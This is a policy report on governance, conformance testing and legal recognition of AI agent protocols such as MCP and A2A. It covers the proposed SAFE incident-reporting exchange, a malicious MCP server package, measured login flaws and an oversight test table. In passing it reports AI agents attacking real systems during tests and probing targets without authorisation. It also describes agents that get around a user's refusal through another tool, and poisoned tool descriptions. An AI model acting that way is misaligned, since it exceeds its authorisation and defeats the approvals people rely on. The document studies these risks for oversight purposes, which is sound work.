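| OWASP | Independent non-profit, known for its list of web security risks | A list of the main security risks in agents |

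The newest and largest group is the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, and its governance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports. By early August it had more than 120 members, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them. Microsoft and Cloudflare were, so only some of the AAIF's Platinum members had joined.

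The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes an agent as several layers, from the model to the hardware. One layer applies rules, budgets and approvals, and another can isolate an agent, stop it and undo its actions. These layers cover more of the six oversight functions than MCP's specification does. So far, though, the page only outlines what needs protecting, and a developer can't check a product against it.

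### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The alliance's main proposal is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect incident reports. The name causes confusion because OpenSSF has SAFE-MCP, which helps people find weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Ubuntu's *Securing Agentic AI in Practice* expands SAFE-MCP as "Security Analysis Framework for Evaluation of Model Context Protocol".

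Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report problems in confidence. Members would report incidents in which an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, revealed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator had become suspicious. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines:

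- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days

A company could not avoid reporting an event by calling it an honest mistake, because "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". That wording matters because in July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems during what were meant to be tests.

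SAFE could improve record-keeping a good deal. Investigators would want tool calls, identities, approval events and a complete timeline, so companies that expected to supply these would have a reason to keep them in a form others could read. However, the proposal offers no formal legal protection to a company that discloses its own failure, whereas pilots who report to NASA's system can avoid some penalties. Also, the developers of the agents in the July incidents were not members when the alliance published the draft. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to file its first report.

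### Whether so many security groups are a problem

Five groups are less of a problem than five protocols would be, because a developer can read the advice of both CoSAI and OWASP and follow whichever is stricter, and different headings in the two lists do not cause messages to fail. The groups' membership also overlaps. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) names Microsoft and Nvidia among its main sponsors, and both companies helped to launch the newer alliance.

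The difficulty begins when groups write specifications as well as advice. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that the CSAI Foundation has taken over a specification called Autonomous Action Runtime Management. If the alliance wrote its own rules for controlling agents as they run, developers could face two sets of interfaces for the same job.

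Incident reports can already be incompatible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that organisations that receive reports of flaws in AI systems ask for different information, classify harms differently and follow different rules about sharing. A researcher who reports a flaw to one developer has to start over with the next. The initiative built a reporting tool in response, so it has an interest in describing the problem, but anyone can compare the forms. SAFE could reduce this duplication if the existing channels accepted its format, but would otherwise add another place to file reports.

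### Chinese and ITU standards

China is the most likely place for a separate stack, because it has its own large platforms and US export controls have already separated other parts of its technology from America's. So far, though, its biggest companies appear to be adopting shared protocols. Huawei's phone assistant already uses A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect through it with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers. A user can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call. Ant Group and Alibaba also belong to the AAIF, so several of China's largest technology companies now have some stake in the same protocols as their American competitors.

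Chinese developers have started alternatives, such as Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that serves many of the same purposes as A2A and uses decentralised identifiers for agents. A rival specification alone does not make a national stack, since developers anywhere can use it and Chinese companies do not have to.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, could give a national approach more weight. Governments are its members, and companies take part in its technical work. Its standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law or requires them in public contracts. Like OSI, its agent standards may come too late to displace protocols already in use, but a large country could still make them compulsory at home.

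A split could also happen above the protocol. Chinese and European agents might both use A2A while each government required agents to carry an identity credential from its own registry. Messages would still pass between the two regions, but the receiving company would reject them all because the sender lacked the required credential. Testing for a national stack therefore means checking which credentials an agent needs as well as which protocol it uses.

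### When fragmentation harms oversight

An agent may complete its task across two incompatible systems without preserving the information its supervisors need. Suppose the traveller approves one deposit of €200. Their application records both the amount and the limit of a single payment. The hotel's system has only a field for "approved", so the translator between the two systems fills in "yes". If the hotel's agent later charges a second deposit, the hotel's records show a valid approval for it, but the traveller's records show none.

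Logs can fragment in the same way. Without a shared trace identifier, the travel manager has to match entries by time. If an airline handles 300 agent bookings a minute and the clocks may differ by up to a minute in either direction, each entry has about 600 possible matches. The price or the passenger's name will usually narrow them down, but privacy rules may keep those details out of the log.

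A buyer can test for fragmentation before relying on two systems together. They can send a single booking through both, then check whether the last company can identify the traveller, whether the spending limit arrived intact, whether a stop command reaches every agent, and whether all the log entries can be found with one identifier. A successful booking is not enough to pass. If the spending limit is lost along the way, fragmentation is already harming oversight.

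### When rivalry helps

A single standard can preserve a bad decision for years. MCP still supports its weak first method of client registration as a fallback. If the whole industry had agreed on one identity scheme in early 2025, it might have chosen one just as weak, and thousands more products would depend on it.

Competition also lets people see working versions of features that a standard lacks, rather than only written proposals. Vouched's demonstration of approval for individual tools worked with an existing MCP testing program, which made it much harder to argue that such approval is impractical. MCP's maintainers can now borrow the idea, improve on it or explain why they prefer something else.

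The benefit of rivalry depends on the rival being good enough to adopt and on people being able to switch. ACP met both conditions in 2025, when its team could bring ideas to an unfinished A2A and its users had little to convert. Rivalry is less useful once each scheme has its own merchants, contracts and stored credentials, because every participant has a reason to defend the version it already supports. Rivalry also spreads a small number of security experts across many committees.

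It makes sense to tolerate different designs for functions that stay within one product, such as the wording of an approval prompt, and to press for agreement on information that has to pass between companies. For approvals, that information includes at least the action, the limit, the expiry date and the person who agreed. The consumer group's own protocol would do the least damage if it came with a converter to MCP's confirmation messages that rejected any approval whose limits it could not translate.

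## Checking whether written rules change deployed agents

Even if MCP's maintainers adopted the consumer group's narrower rule, travellers would benefit only once airlines' servers actually waited for an answer before charging anyone. A rule gets from the text into products in four main ways:

- Developers build on a software kit that follows the rule by default.
- A foundation lets only products that pass a conformance test use a name or logo.
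- A registry refuses or removes entries that break the rule.
- Buyers turn down products that don't follow it.

MCP has made the most progress with software development kits. Neither MCP nor A2A appears to have a name or logo that products can use only after passing a test.

### Software kits

MCP went without official conformance tests for more than a year. The maintainers scheduled the first ones for 23 January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, and a ranking of the official kits for a month later. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out the current requirements, including these:

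| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for a new version of MCP | Before its release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Fix for a critical bug | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

Model Context Protocol lists its software development kits for Python, TypeScript, Go and C# in Tier 1 and those for Java and Rust in Tier 2. A kit can drop a tier if its tests fail continuously for four weeks.

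A software development kit can have a 100% pass rate and reach Tier 1 without following most of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) clauses on approval. The pass rate excludes tests that are pending, skipped or in dispute. Under MCP's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, a kit that ignores a recommendation (a "SHOULD") gets a warning, not a failure, and requirements on what an application displays need no test.

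Tier 1 kits must support elicitation, the feature that lets a server send the user a question. An airline's developer who uses one of these kits can add the question "Buy this ticket?" without writing the message format, but still decides whether to include it.

The seven-day deadline for critical bugs is similarly limited because it applies only once maintainers agree that something is a bug. In the OX Security dispute, Anthropic said the unchecked start command was not a vulnerability.

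### The Kubernetes name and its test

Kubernetes shows how a foundation can give a test commercial weight. By 2017 there were more than 60 known versions of the software from different vendors, and customers wanted programs written for one version to run on the others. The project and the CNCF responded with a certification programme, which Kubernetes (2017) announced that October. It works as follows:

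1. A vendor runs the published tests on its own product.
2. It submits the results in a pull request and accepts the programme's terms.
3. A reviewer approves the submission.
4. The vendor may then use the "Certified Kubernetes" logo and combine the Kubernetes mark with its product's name. Data Center Dynamics' *Certified Kubernetes program sets standards for containers* reports that uncertified products may do neither.
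5. The vendor repeats the test every year with the current or previous version.

Vendors test their own products for Kubernetes certification, but any customer can run the same test and expose a false result. The contributors responsible for Kubernetes' architecture decide what certification requires, so a vendor can't get an easier test just by paying dues. The programme had certified 32 distributions and vendors at its full launch, and CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* now puts the total at more than 90 products.

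The threat of losing the name worked because vendors wanted the name and customers recognised it. But the test covers common functions, not safety. A newer CNCF programme for platforms that run AI comes closer to oversight because it also covers sandboxes for agents. CNCF (2026) reported in March that it had certified 31 platforms, up from 18 when the programme launched the previous November. In March, vendors were still assessing themselves, with automated tests planned for later in the year.

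Certification also covers only what the test checks. TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts* points out that some of the open projects CNCF leaders cite as emerging standards still have to work with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software. Similarly, an agent's software could pass every MCP test even if its model ignored the user's instructions.

MCP has a test suite but no equivalent of the Kubernetes mark. The suite covers applications and servers, includes tests of authorisation, and is open to anyone, but it is unstable, according to a copy of its instructions from Model Context Protocol. On 14 September, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched the first official MCP certification, which is for people. Holders have shown that they understand MCP's architecture and can apply the protocol responsibly, but a server they work on may still ignore refusals.

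A2A also has an official test suite, the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*. The version written for A2A 0.3.0 tests mandatory requirements separately from optional ones. Developers run it against a live agent, so a customer could use it to check a supplier's claims.

### Registries and the fake Postmark package

MCP's official registry checks who publishes a server but does little to check the server itself. Publishers must prove control of the internet domain or GitHub account in a server's name, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. When the registry opened in September 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) said that users could report malicious servers and impostors, and that maintainers could then remove them. But under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and maintainers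 remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

The maintainers designed the registry for use by other catalogues, which can add their own checks, rather than directly by applications. This is reasonable for a volunteer project, but it means a safety rule reaches users through the registry only if the operators of those catalogues enforce it. The official registry is still in preview, and its working group's April 2026 charter included no date for the general release of its interface (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A leaves even more to others, since agent cards are usually hosted on the agents' own websites.

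The unofficial Postmark server is an example of what such checks can miss. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a developer uploaded the package to npm, a public store of JavaScript code, on 15 September 2025. The harmful version followed two days later, after fifteen harmless ones by Postmark's count.

The publisher had copied a legitimate project and added one line that sent them a blind copy of every email. The package was downloaded 1,500 times a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Koi Security, an outside firm, discovered the theft. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that the package disappeared only after Koi contacted the developer.

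Most of MCP's safeguards would not have exposed this server. It handled MCP's messages correctly, so it could have passed a conformance test. An approval screen would have shown the email the model wrote, but the server added the extra recipient afterwards. The registry's name check would have stopped a stranger from publishing under Postmark's domain, but not from using a similar title under their own account. The registry relies partly on package stores such as npm to scan code, and people downloaded this package from npm.

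Email logs were more useful because they might show an unfamiliar recipient, and Postmark told affected users to check them. A company could also have avoided the package by allowing only servers published by the service they connect to, since Postmark had not published one on npm.

### Buyers who insist

Some companies can already impose such a rule on their own staff. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (November 2025) described a Visual Studio Code setting that lets an employer supply a list of MCP servers and either recommend them or block staff from connecting to any others.

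This gives a large buyer some power over suppliers. If the travel manager's company and a hundred others admitted only airline servers that wait for confirmation, an airline would have a commercial reason to comply. But the setting controls only which servers staff can use. Somebody still has to test what each server does before it goes on the list, and again when it changes, and private travellers have no purchasing department to do this.

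### Flaws in deployed MCP servers

The most detailed evidence about deployed systems is on how they handle logins. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 28,715 possible servers using two search engines for internet-connected machines. Each was sent MCP's opening message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one was misidentified.

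Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were for tests or demonstrations, so this is not necessarily a breach. But one sampled server let anyone who could connect read a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its operator had left it open by mistake.

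Zhou and colleagues then examined 119 servers that use OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's authorisation scheme is based. They recorded the messages exchanged during a login, altered some to see whether the server would reject them, and confirmed each flaw by hand. Every server had at least one flaw, and they found 325 in total. The table lists five of the nine types.

| What the login system did | Servers out of 119 |
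|---|---|
| Let an anonymous stranger register any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Did not insist on a check that the program collecting the access is the one that requested it | 81 (68.1%) |
| Asked for consent without showing where the access would go | 72 (60.5%) |
| Accepted a return address other than the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Accepted a used login code a second time | 6 (5.0%) |

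The first flaw lets an attacker register their own website as the place to send the result of a login. The attacker sends the victim a link, the victim logs in on the genuine page, and the code that grants access goes to the attacker. A consent screen that shows that website's address gives the victim a last chance to notice. In total, 115 servers (96.6%) had this flaw or a second, less common registration flaw. The operator of the login system could have prevented all five flaws.

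The 96.6% applies only to the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. They found 2,428 servers with OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised the older method of letting applications register themselves, and then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. They excluded 316 because of strict corporate access controls, and those may well have been safer.

Zhou and colleagues want the specification to require limits on return addresses rather than just recommend them, which implies that a server could have the most common flaw without breaching a MUST. Their figures therefore reflect weak rules as well as poor compliance. Flaws are also common in ordinary login services. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), whose work Zhou and colleagues cite, tested 100 of these services and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

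The differences between the flaws may be more informative than the total. Only six servers accepted a used code, perhaps because login software has long prevented this by default. Software defaults may also have spread a weakness, self-registration, which Zhou and colleagues suggest developers choose because it is convenient and ready-made software includes it.

### What the surveys say about permission and approval

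There is less evidence on permission. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling, so one person's permission can serve somebody else's agent. Hasan and colleagues (2025) found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, and users may rely on such descriptions when deciding what to approve.

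Zhou and colleagues' measurement of consent screens comes closest to testing approval, but it covers only the first connection to a service. These studies all concentrate on servers and don't measure how often applications request approval before an agent spends money or deletes a file, or whether a refusal always stops the action. A rule on approval could therefore fail in many applications without affecting any of these figures.

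### Agent cards on the web

*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) checked whether companies publish A2A agent cards in the right place and format. Of the 22,341 web hosts taken from Lane's catalogue of programming interfaces, 20,185 answered. Only 65 providers had a card. Lane judged that ten of these cards passed every structural check, 14 had minor faults, and 41 had serious ones.

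The count of ten is probably too low. Lane treats the field name "supportedInterfaces" as an error, but it replaced "additionalInterfaces" in A2A 1.0, so some cards that Lane failed may be correct. Other faults are real under either version. For example, twelve cards did not present the agent's skills as a list. Fifteen providers had left their card at an address that A2A abandoned in version 0.3, where current software will not look for it.

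Lane blames the mistakes on a lack of feedback, since no validator or registry had warned these companies about them. A2A's test suite could find many of them, but only if a provider knows about it and chooses to run it. The sample comes from a catalogue of programming interfaces, so it would miss agents that companies share only with partners. A valid card also doesn't show how the agent handles approvals.

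### How encryption spread across the web

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages, became a standard in 2000. The technology worked, but for years it was used mainly for financial transactions, because the payment card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still did not use encryption by default, and most smaller sites did not support it at all.

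Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to cost and incentives. A website needed a certificate, which cost money and was difficult to install. A site that did without one suffered little direct loss, since its visitors bore most of the risk. Three changes then helped encryption spread:

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project, offered free certificates and made them easier to install.
- Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites.
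- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The federal deadline passed before the 2017 count, so the mandate alone did not move the web to encryption. Because the three changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed. But they complemented one another, since free certificates made encryption cheaper and warnings discouraged sites from going without it.

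Besides warnings in MCP's software kits, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers offer free, automatic scanning and certification of servers, and that large companies or government agencies require certified servers. Warnings would be harder to get right than they were for browsers, which can detect an unencrypted connection directly. An application can't check in advance whether an airline's server will comply with a refusal, so it would have to rely on somebody's earlier test.

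Two other internet standards have spread more slowly. IPv6, the successor to the internet's older addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still reaches only about half of internet users. It isn't compatible with the old system, so early adopters faced extra costs. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the Domain Name System, dates from 2005. Its adoption is still below 10%, partly because each adopter gains little until others join.

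The consumer group's rule avoids the problem that held back DNSSEC, because an airline whose server waits for confirmation protects its own customers immediately, even if no other airline does the same. Signed approvals that pass between companies are harder to get adopted, because they are useless until both the traveller's application and the airline support them.

### What an oversight test would check

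A test of approval should check whether the action goes ahead, not just whether a message arrives. If the airline provides a test account and a list of purchases, the tester can check the list directly. The server's reply is not enough, because a faulty server could report that it had cancelled a sale and still charge the card.

| Test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Requests a ticket and answers the server's question with "no" | No purchase |
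| Silence | Leaves the question unanswered until it expires | No purchase |
| Changed terms | Approves a fare of €180, then resends the request at €480 | A new question and no purchase |
| Repeat | Sends the same approval twice | One purchase |
| Stop | Cancels while the server is working | No purchase, or a clear report that the sale has gone through |
| Workaround | Refuses a purchase in the application, then lets the agent continue | The agent does not buy the ticket through another tool |

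Software could run the first five tests on a server. The sixth tests the application and its model, which may behave differently each time, so the tester has to repeat it. If an agent gets around a refusal once in 100 attempts, it has about an 82% chance of passing all 20 of 20 trials (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The tester would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A program can detect whether a purchase request reaches the server after the traveller has pressed "refuse", so the exemption for display requirements is less of an obstacle than it appears.

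Several of these tests go beyond what MCP now requires. Its official suite tests only written requirements, so the maintainers would have to change the specification before adding these tests. A foundation could instead create a separate mark for products that pass them. As in the Kubernetes programme, customers could rerun the tests, and vendors would lose the mark if they didn't renew it.

None of the six tests shows whether people pay attention to the prompts. Researchers would need volunteers to test that. They could put a wrong date in one of 40 prompts and count how many volunteers refuse it. Application developers could then compare a design with prompts for everything to one with prompts only for the two payments.

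### Whether agents change too fast for the comparison

One could object to the comparison with internet history because agents change much faster than websites did. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's susceptibility to scams stays fairly stable, while companies update the models behind agents every few months. An update could make an agent better at spotting malicious instructions without any change to the protocol. It could also introduce a weakness that didn't exist when the rules were written.

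Problems are most likely to be fixed faster where one company controls the product. The maker of a popular chatbot can change its approval prompts for all its users in a single update. Thousands of separate operators run MCP servers, and a better model does not fix their login systems. According to Model Context Protocol, all four Tier 1 kits supported the July 2026 version of MCP for testing before its release. Each operator still had to install the new kit and adapt its server.

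Rules are already becoming outdated. Within about a year, MCP went from no mandatory authentication to a detailed scheme based on OAuth. Zhou and colleagues think this pace contributed to the flaws they found. Many developers seem to have implemented just enough to make connections work. The fifteen agent cards at an abandoned address are a smaller example of the same problem.

The speed of change therefore affects the four routes differently. Rules about what passes between companies, such as waiting for an answer before charging a card, can stay the same while models improve, and kits can spread them. Test results for a whole agent go out of date sooner. Kubernetes vendors renew their certification once a year, but an agent that passed the workaround test in January might run on a different model by March. Its maker would have to repeat the test with every new model.

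## Turning a de facto standard into a recognised or legal one

A government can give an airline stronger reasons to wait for a traveller's confirmation than a foundation can. It can refuse to buy tickets from airlines whose servers don't wait, or require airlines by law to wait. Either way, officials need a text to refer to. A de facto standard can become that text if an international standards body adopts it, public bodies cite it in purchasing or guidance, or a law refers to it.

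### Submission to ISO and IEC

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee for information technology called JTC 1, which is separate from the European JTC 21. It can adopt a finished specification from an outside group as a "publicly available specification". The procedure has four steps:

1. JTC 1 approves the outside group as a submitter, at first for two years.
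2. The group submits its specification with a report on how it reached agreement, what patents apply and who will maintain the text.
3. National standards bodies vote over 12 weeks. Approval needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating members vote, eight can therefore reject the text.
4. The group and the committee deal with the comments, and ISO and IEC publish the standard.

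The Linux Foundation has used this route through an affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation, which became an approved submitter in 2020. Its first submission was OpenChain, a set of requirements for how a company manages compliance with open-source licences. It then submitted SPDX, a format for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software.

| | OpenChain | SPDX |
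|---|---|---|
| First version | 2016 | 2011 |
| Submitted | May 2020 | October 2020 |
| Published | December 2020, as ISO/IEC 5230 | August 2021, as ISO/IEC 5962 |
| Time taken | About seven months | About ten months |
| What changed | Mainly the layout; the requirements stayed the same | Mainly the layout, with small corrections |

Both were quick because the projects had already spent years on the text. The vote gave other countries a chance to object but hardly changed the wording. It mainly changed the standards' status. A buyer in any country can put an ISO/IEC number in a contract, and trade law gives governments a reason to look at international standards first. OMB (2016), the US president's budget office, reminds federal agencies of this duty in Circular A-119, its policy on standards.

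MCP is harder to submit because it changes so often. If the AAIF submitted the version due on 30 March 2027 that same day, and the process took as long as it did for OpenChain or SPDX, ISO and IEC would publish the standard between late October 2027 and late January 2028. MCP's September release would already have replaced that version. SPDX has the same problem. When version 3.0 came out in April 2024, the ISO/IEC standard still described version 2.2.1.

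OpenChain has aged better because it describes what a company's process must achieve, not the format of a message. The consumer group's rule, that a server must wait for any confirmation it requests, is similar. A short standard of such rules would suit this route better than all of MCP.

The group could also request changes during the vote, through the committees that prepare comments for national standards bodies. But the vote comes late in the process, and a submitter that dislikes the requested changes can withdraw its text.

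### Reference in public purchasing and guidance

A public body can act sooner. It decides what its suppliers' products must do, chooses a specification that covers those requirements, puts it in a tender or guidance document, and decides what proof to accept. OMB's circular sets no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and certification by an outside tester, so a test that suppliers run themselves and buyers can repeat, as in the Kubernetes programme, could be enough.

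A government can recognise a specification before a formal standards body does. In July 2021 an agency of the US Commerce Department published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials and named three suitable formats. One was SPDX, which ISO and IEC published as a standard a month later. Another was CycloneDX, which was not a formal standard at the time.

A new administration can remove purchasing rules that an earlier one introduced. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how OMB withdrew two government-wide memos on the security of software that agencies buy. Each agency now decides more for itself. An airline that had changed its server to satisfy such a memo might keep the change, but new suppliers would have less reason to copy it.

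### The American test: Circular A-119

Under the circular, federal agencies should prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards the government writes for itself. Essential Patent Blog lists five attributes that a body's process needs to produce such standards: openness, balance of representation, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The table applies these attributes to MCP and the AAIF.

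| Test | What it requires | MCP and the AAIF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms under public procedures | Anyone can work on MCP without paying dues, but core maintainers join by invitation | Mostly passes |
| Balance | Many kinds of party take part, and no single interest dominates decisions | Employees of the Platinum members hold every core maintainer post, and those companies have eight of the nine board seats | Fails |
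| Due process | Written rules, proper notice, time to comment and a fair way to settle disagreements | MCP has published rules, comment periods and reasons for rejections. Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy at the AAIF | Unclear |
| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | Authors can appeal some working group decisions, but either lead maintainer can veto what other maintainers decide | Probably fails |
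| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections | Working groups look for consensus, but core maintainers can accept a proposal by five votes to three | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the due process requirement is met, partly because the test has several parts. The circular requires "sufficient time to review drafts and prepare views and objections", as quoted in the building magazine Walls & Ceilings. MCP working groups can make a decision in as little as five days, which may be enough for a full-time engineer at Google but not for a volunteer at a consumer group.

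The failure to meet the balance requirement is clearer, although the circular sets no numerical limit. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, does set limits. Under its criteria (ANSI, 2021), no interest category should make up more than a third of a group writing a safety-related standard, or a majority of a group writing any other standard. A group of eight writing safety rules could therefore include at most two people from any one category.

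The result depends on the choice of categories. A cloud provider might argue that its interests differ from a model developer's. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, points out that balance and the other criteria lack a generally accepted definition. Missing ANSI's threshold also would not prove that MCP fails OMB's test, because ANSI considered its own requirements stricter when OMB was revising the circular. Even so, it is hard to find a set of categories in which any of the eight maintainers represents travellers.

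The definition also matters for competition law. A 2004 US law uses almost the same five attributes to decide which standards bodies are exempt from "per se" liability, under which a court condemns an agreement between competitors without weighing its effects. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a case in which an industry group that set standards for testing anti-virus software claimed this exemption. The Justice Department intervened and argued that the court could not simply assume the group qualified. The AAIF's Platinum members compete with one another and control its decisions, so they have their own reason to improve its balance of interests and its appeals process.

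If the AAIF failed the test, it would lose the government's preference, but agencies could still use MCP. OMB lets them choose whichever private standard best meets their needs, and treats the five attributes as one factor among several.

The circular also encourages agencies to join standards bodies, vote in them and help govern them. NIST cannot vote at the AAIF as an Associate member, but its engineers could work on MCP.

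### The European test: Regulation 1025/2012

The EU can let public buyers cite an industry specification in tenders even if no formal standards body has approved it. Under Article 13 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Commission can propose a specification. The Commission consults a platform of governments, industry, standards bodies and other interested groups, and then decides whether the specification meets the criteria in the regulation's Annex II.

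| Test | MCP and the AAIF | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different suppliers already use the specification | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and many others support MCP | Passes |
| It does not conflict with European standards, and none for the same job is likely soon | The European AI committee's main task is the AI Act's requirements, not a protocol for connecting tools | Probably passes |
| A non-profit membership organisation developed it | The Linux Foundation is a non-profit trade association, but Anthropic wrote the first versions alone | Probably passes |
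| Decision-making is open to all interested parties | Discussion is open, but votes on the specification belong to invited maintainers | Unclear |
| Decisions rest on consensus and favour no particular stakeholder | Platinum members employ everyone who votes on the specification | Probably fails |
| The process is transparent, and its organisers seek balanced participation | MCP's proposals and reasons are public, but there are no seats for users | Partly passes |
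| Long-term maintenance is guaranteed | The project has funding and a release schedule, but can drop a feature after a year's notice | Unclear |
| Anyone can get it and license essential patents on fair terms | The text is free under an open licence; patents held by non-contributors could be an exception | Mostly passes |
| It is good enough for competitors to build products that work together | Many have done so | Passes |

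The European test gives more weight to actual use than the American one, which helps MCP. The difficulty is again that a small group makes the decisions about MCP, though the Commission has some freedom in judging how serious that is. A2A would need a separate assessment, because the Commission assesses the specification and not the foundation that hosts it.

Approval would have a limited effect, because permission to ask for a specification makes little difference unless public buyers use it. In April 2014 the Commission identified a first group of internet specifications that public buyers could cite, including IPv6 and DNSSEC, but DNSSEC is still little used.

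### Reference in law

Unlike a purchasing rule, a law can bind companies that sell nothing to the government. The legislature or a regulator sets a duty, such as keeping a record of an agent's actions. It then names a standard, either as the only way to comply or as one accepted way. Regulators and courts enforce the duty and use the standard to help decide whether a company has met it.

Drafters also have to choose between citing a fixed edition of a standard and citing whichever edition is current. US federal regulations normally cite a fixed edition, and the regulator has to amend the rule to adopt a newer one. OMB tells agencies to review these references to keep them current, but reviews take time. If a regulator had required MCP's logging feature in 2025, companies would now be legally obliged to use a feature that the maintainers are phasing out.

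Referring to the current edition avoids this problem but creates a worse one. MCP's core maintainers could then change a legal duty with five votes, without legislators or the public agreeing to the new text, and either lead maintainer could block a change. Both options are poor for a protocol that changes twice a year, which is a reason to refer only to the parts that rarely change.

### Why the AI Act relies on European standards

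The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used to recruit staff or decide who gets credit. Some of these duties resemble the oversight functions. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the people supervising it must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These duties would cover an agent that screens job applications, but not normally one that books trips.

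The Act does not list technical settings that satisfy these duties, but a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested from one of three recognised bodies: CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

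A specification from the AAIF cannot bring this presumption, however good it is. There are three main reasons for the restriction:

- The Commission's request ties the standard to the law. MCP's authors wrote it to connect agents to tools, so a product could follow every clause and still have no stop button.
- Public authorities can check and challenge the result. The Commission assesses the text, and member states or the European Parliament can object to it.
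- Companies cannot take the final decisions alone. Since 2023, only national standards bodies have been able to take the main decisions on a standard that the Commission has requested.

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *James Elliott* case that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, which made these controls more important. If a foundation's specification had the same effect, its maintainers would be writing part of EU law that the EU had neither requested nor reviewed.

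The argument's weak point is that companies are also prominent on the European committees. But in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the committee could compare the draft with a legal text, and MCP's maintainers have no such text to use.

However, the European standards have missed the Commission's original deadline of the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the most important ones by the last quarter of 2026, after which the Commission still has to assess them. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

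Companies may still use MCP in a high-risk system, but they have to show by other means that the whole system complies with the law. Their MCP logs could be part of that evidence. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can also write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. It could take a clause from MCP for them, but would then be responsible for the wording.

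ISO/IEC approval alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity with EU law. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, but the presumption applies only if they do so at the Commission's request and the Commission publishes the standard's reference.

### NIST's work on agents

Governments mostly responded to agents in 2026 with voluntary guidance. The US has tried to encourage industry's protocols instead of writing its own. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports industry-led standards, community-led protocols, and research on agent identity and security. The National Science Foundation contributes by funding security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols. NIST gave the risk of a "fragmented ecosystem" as one reason for the initiative, much as OpenAI did for the AAIF.

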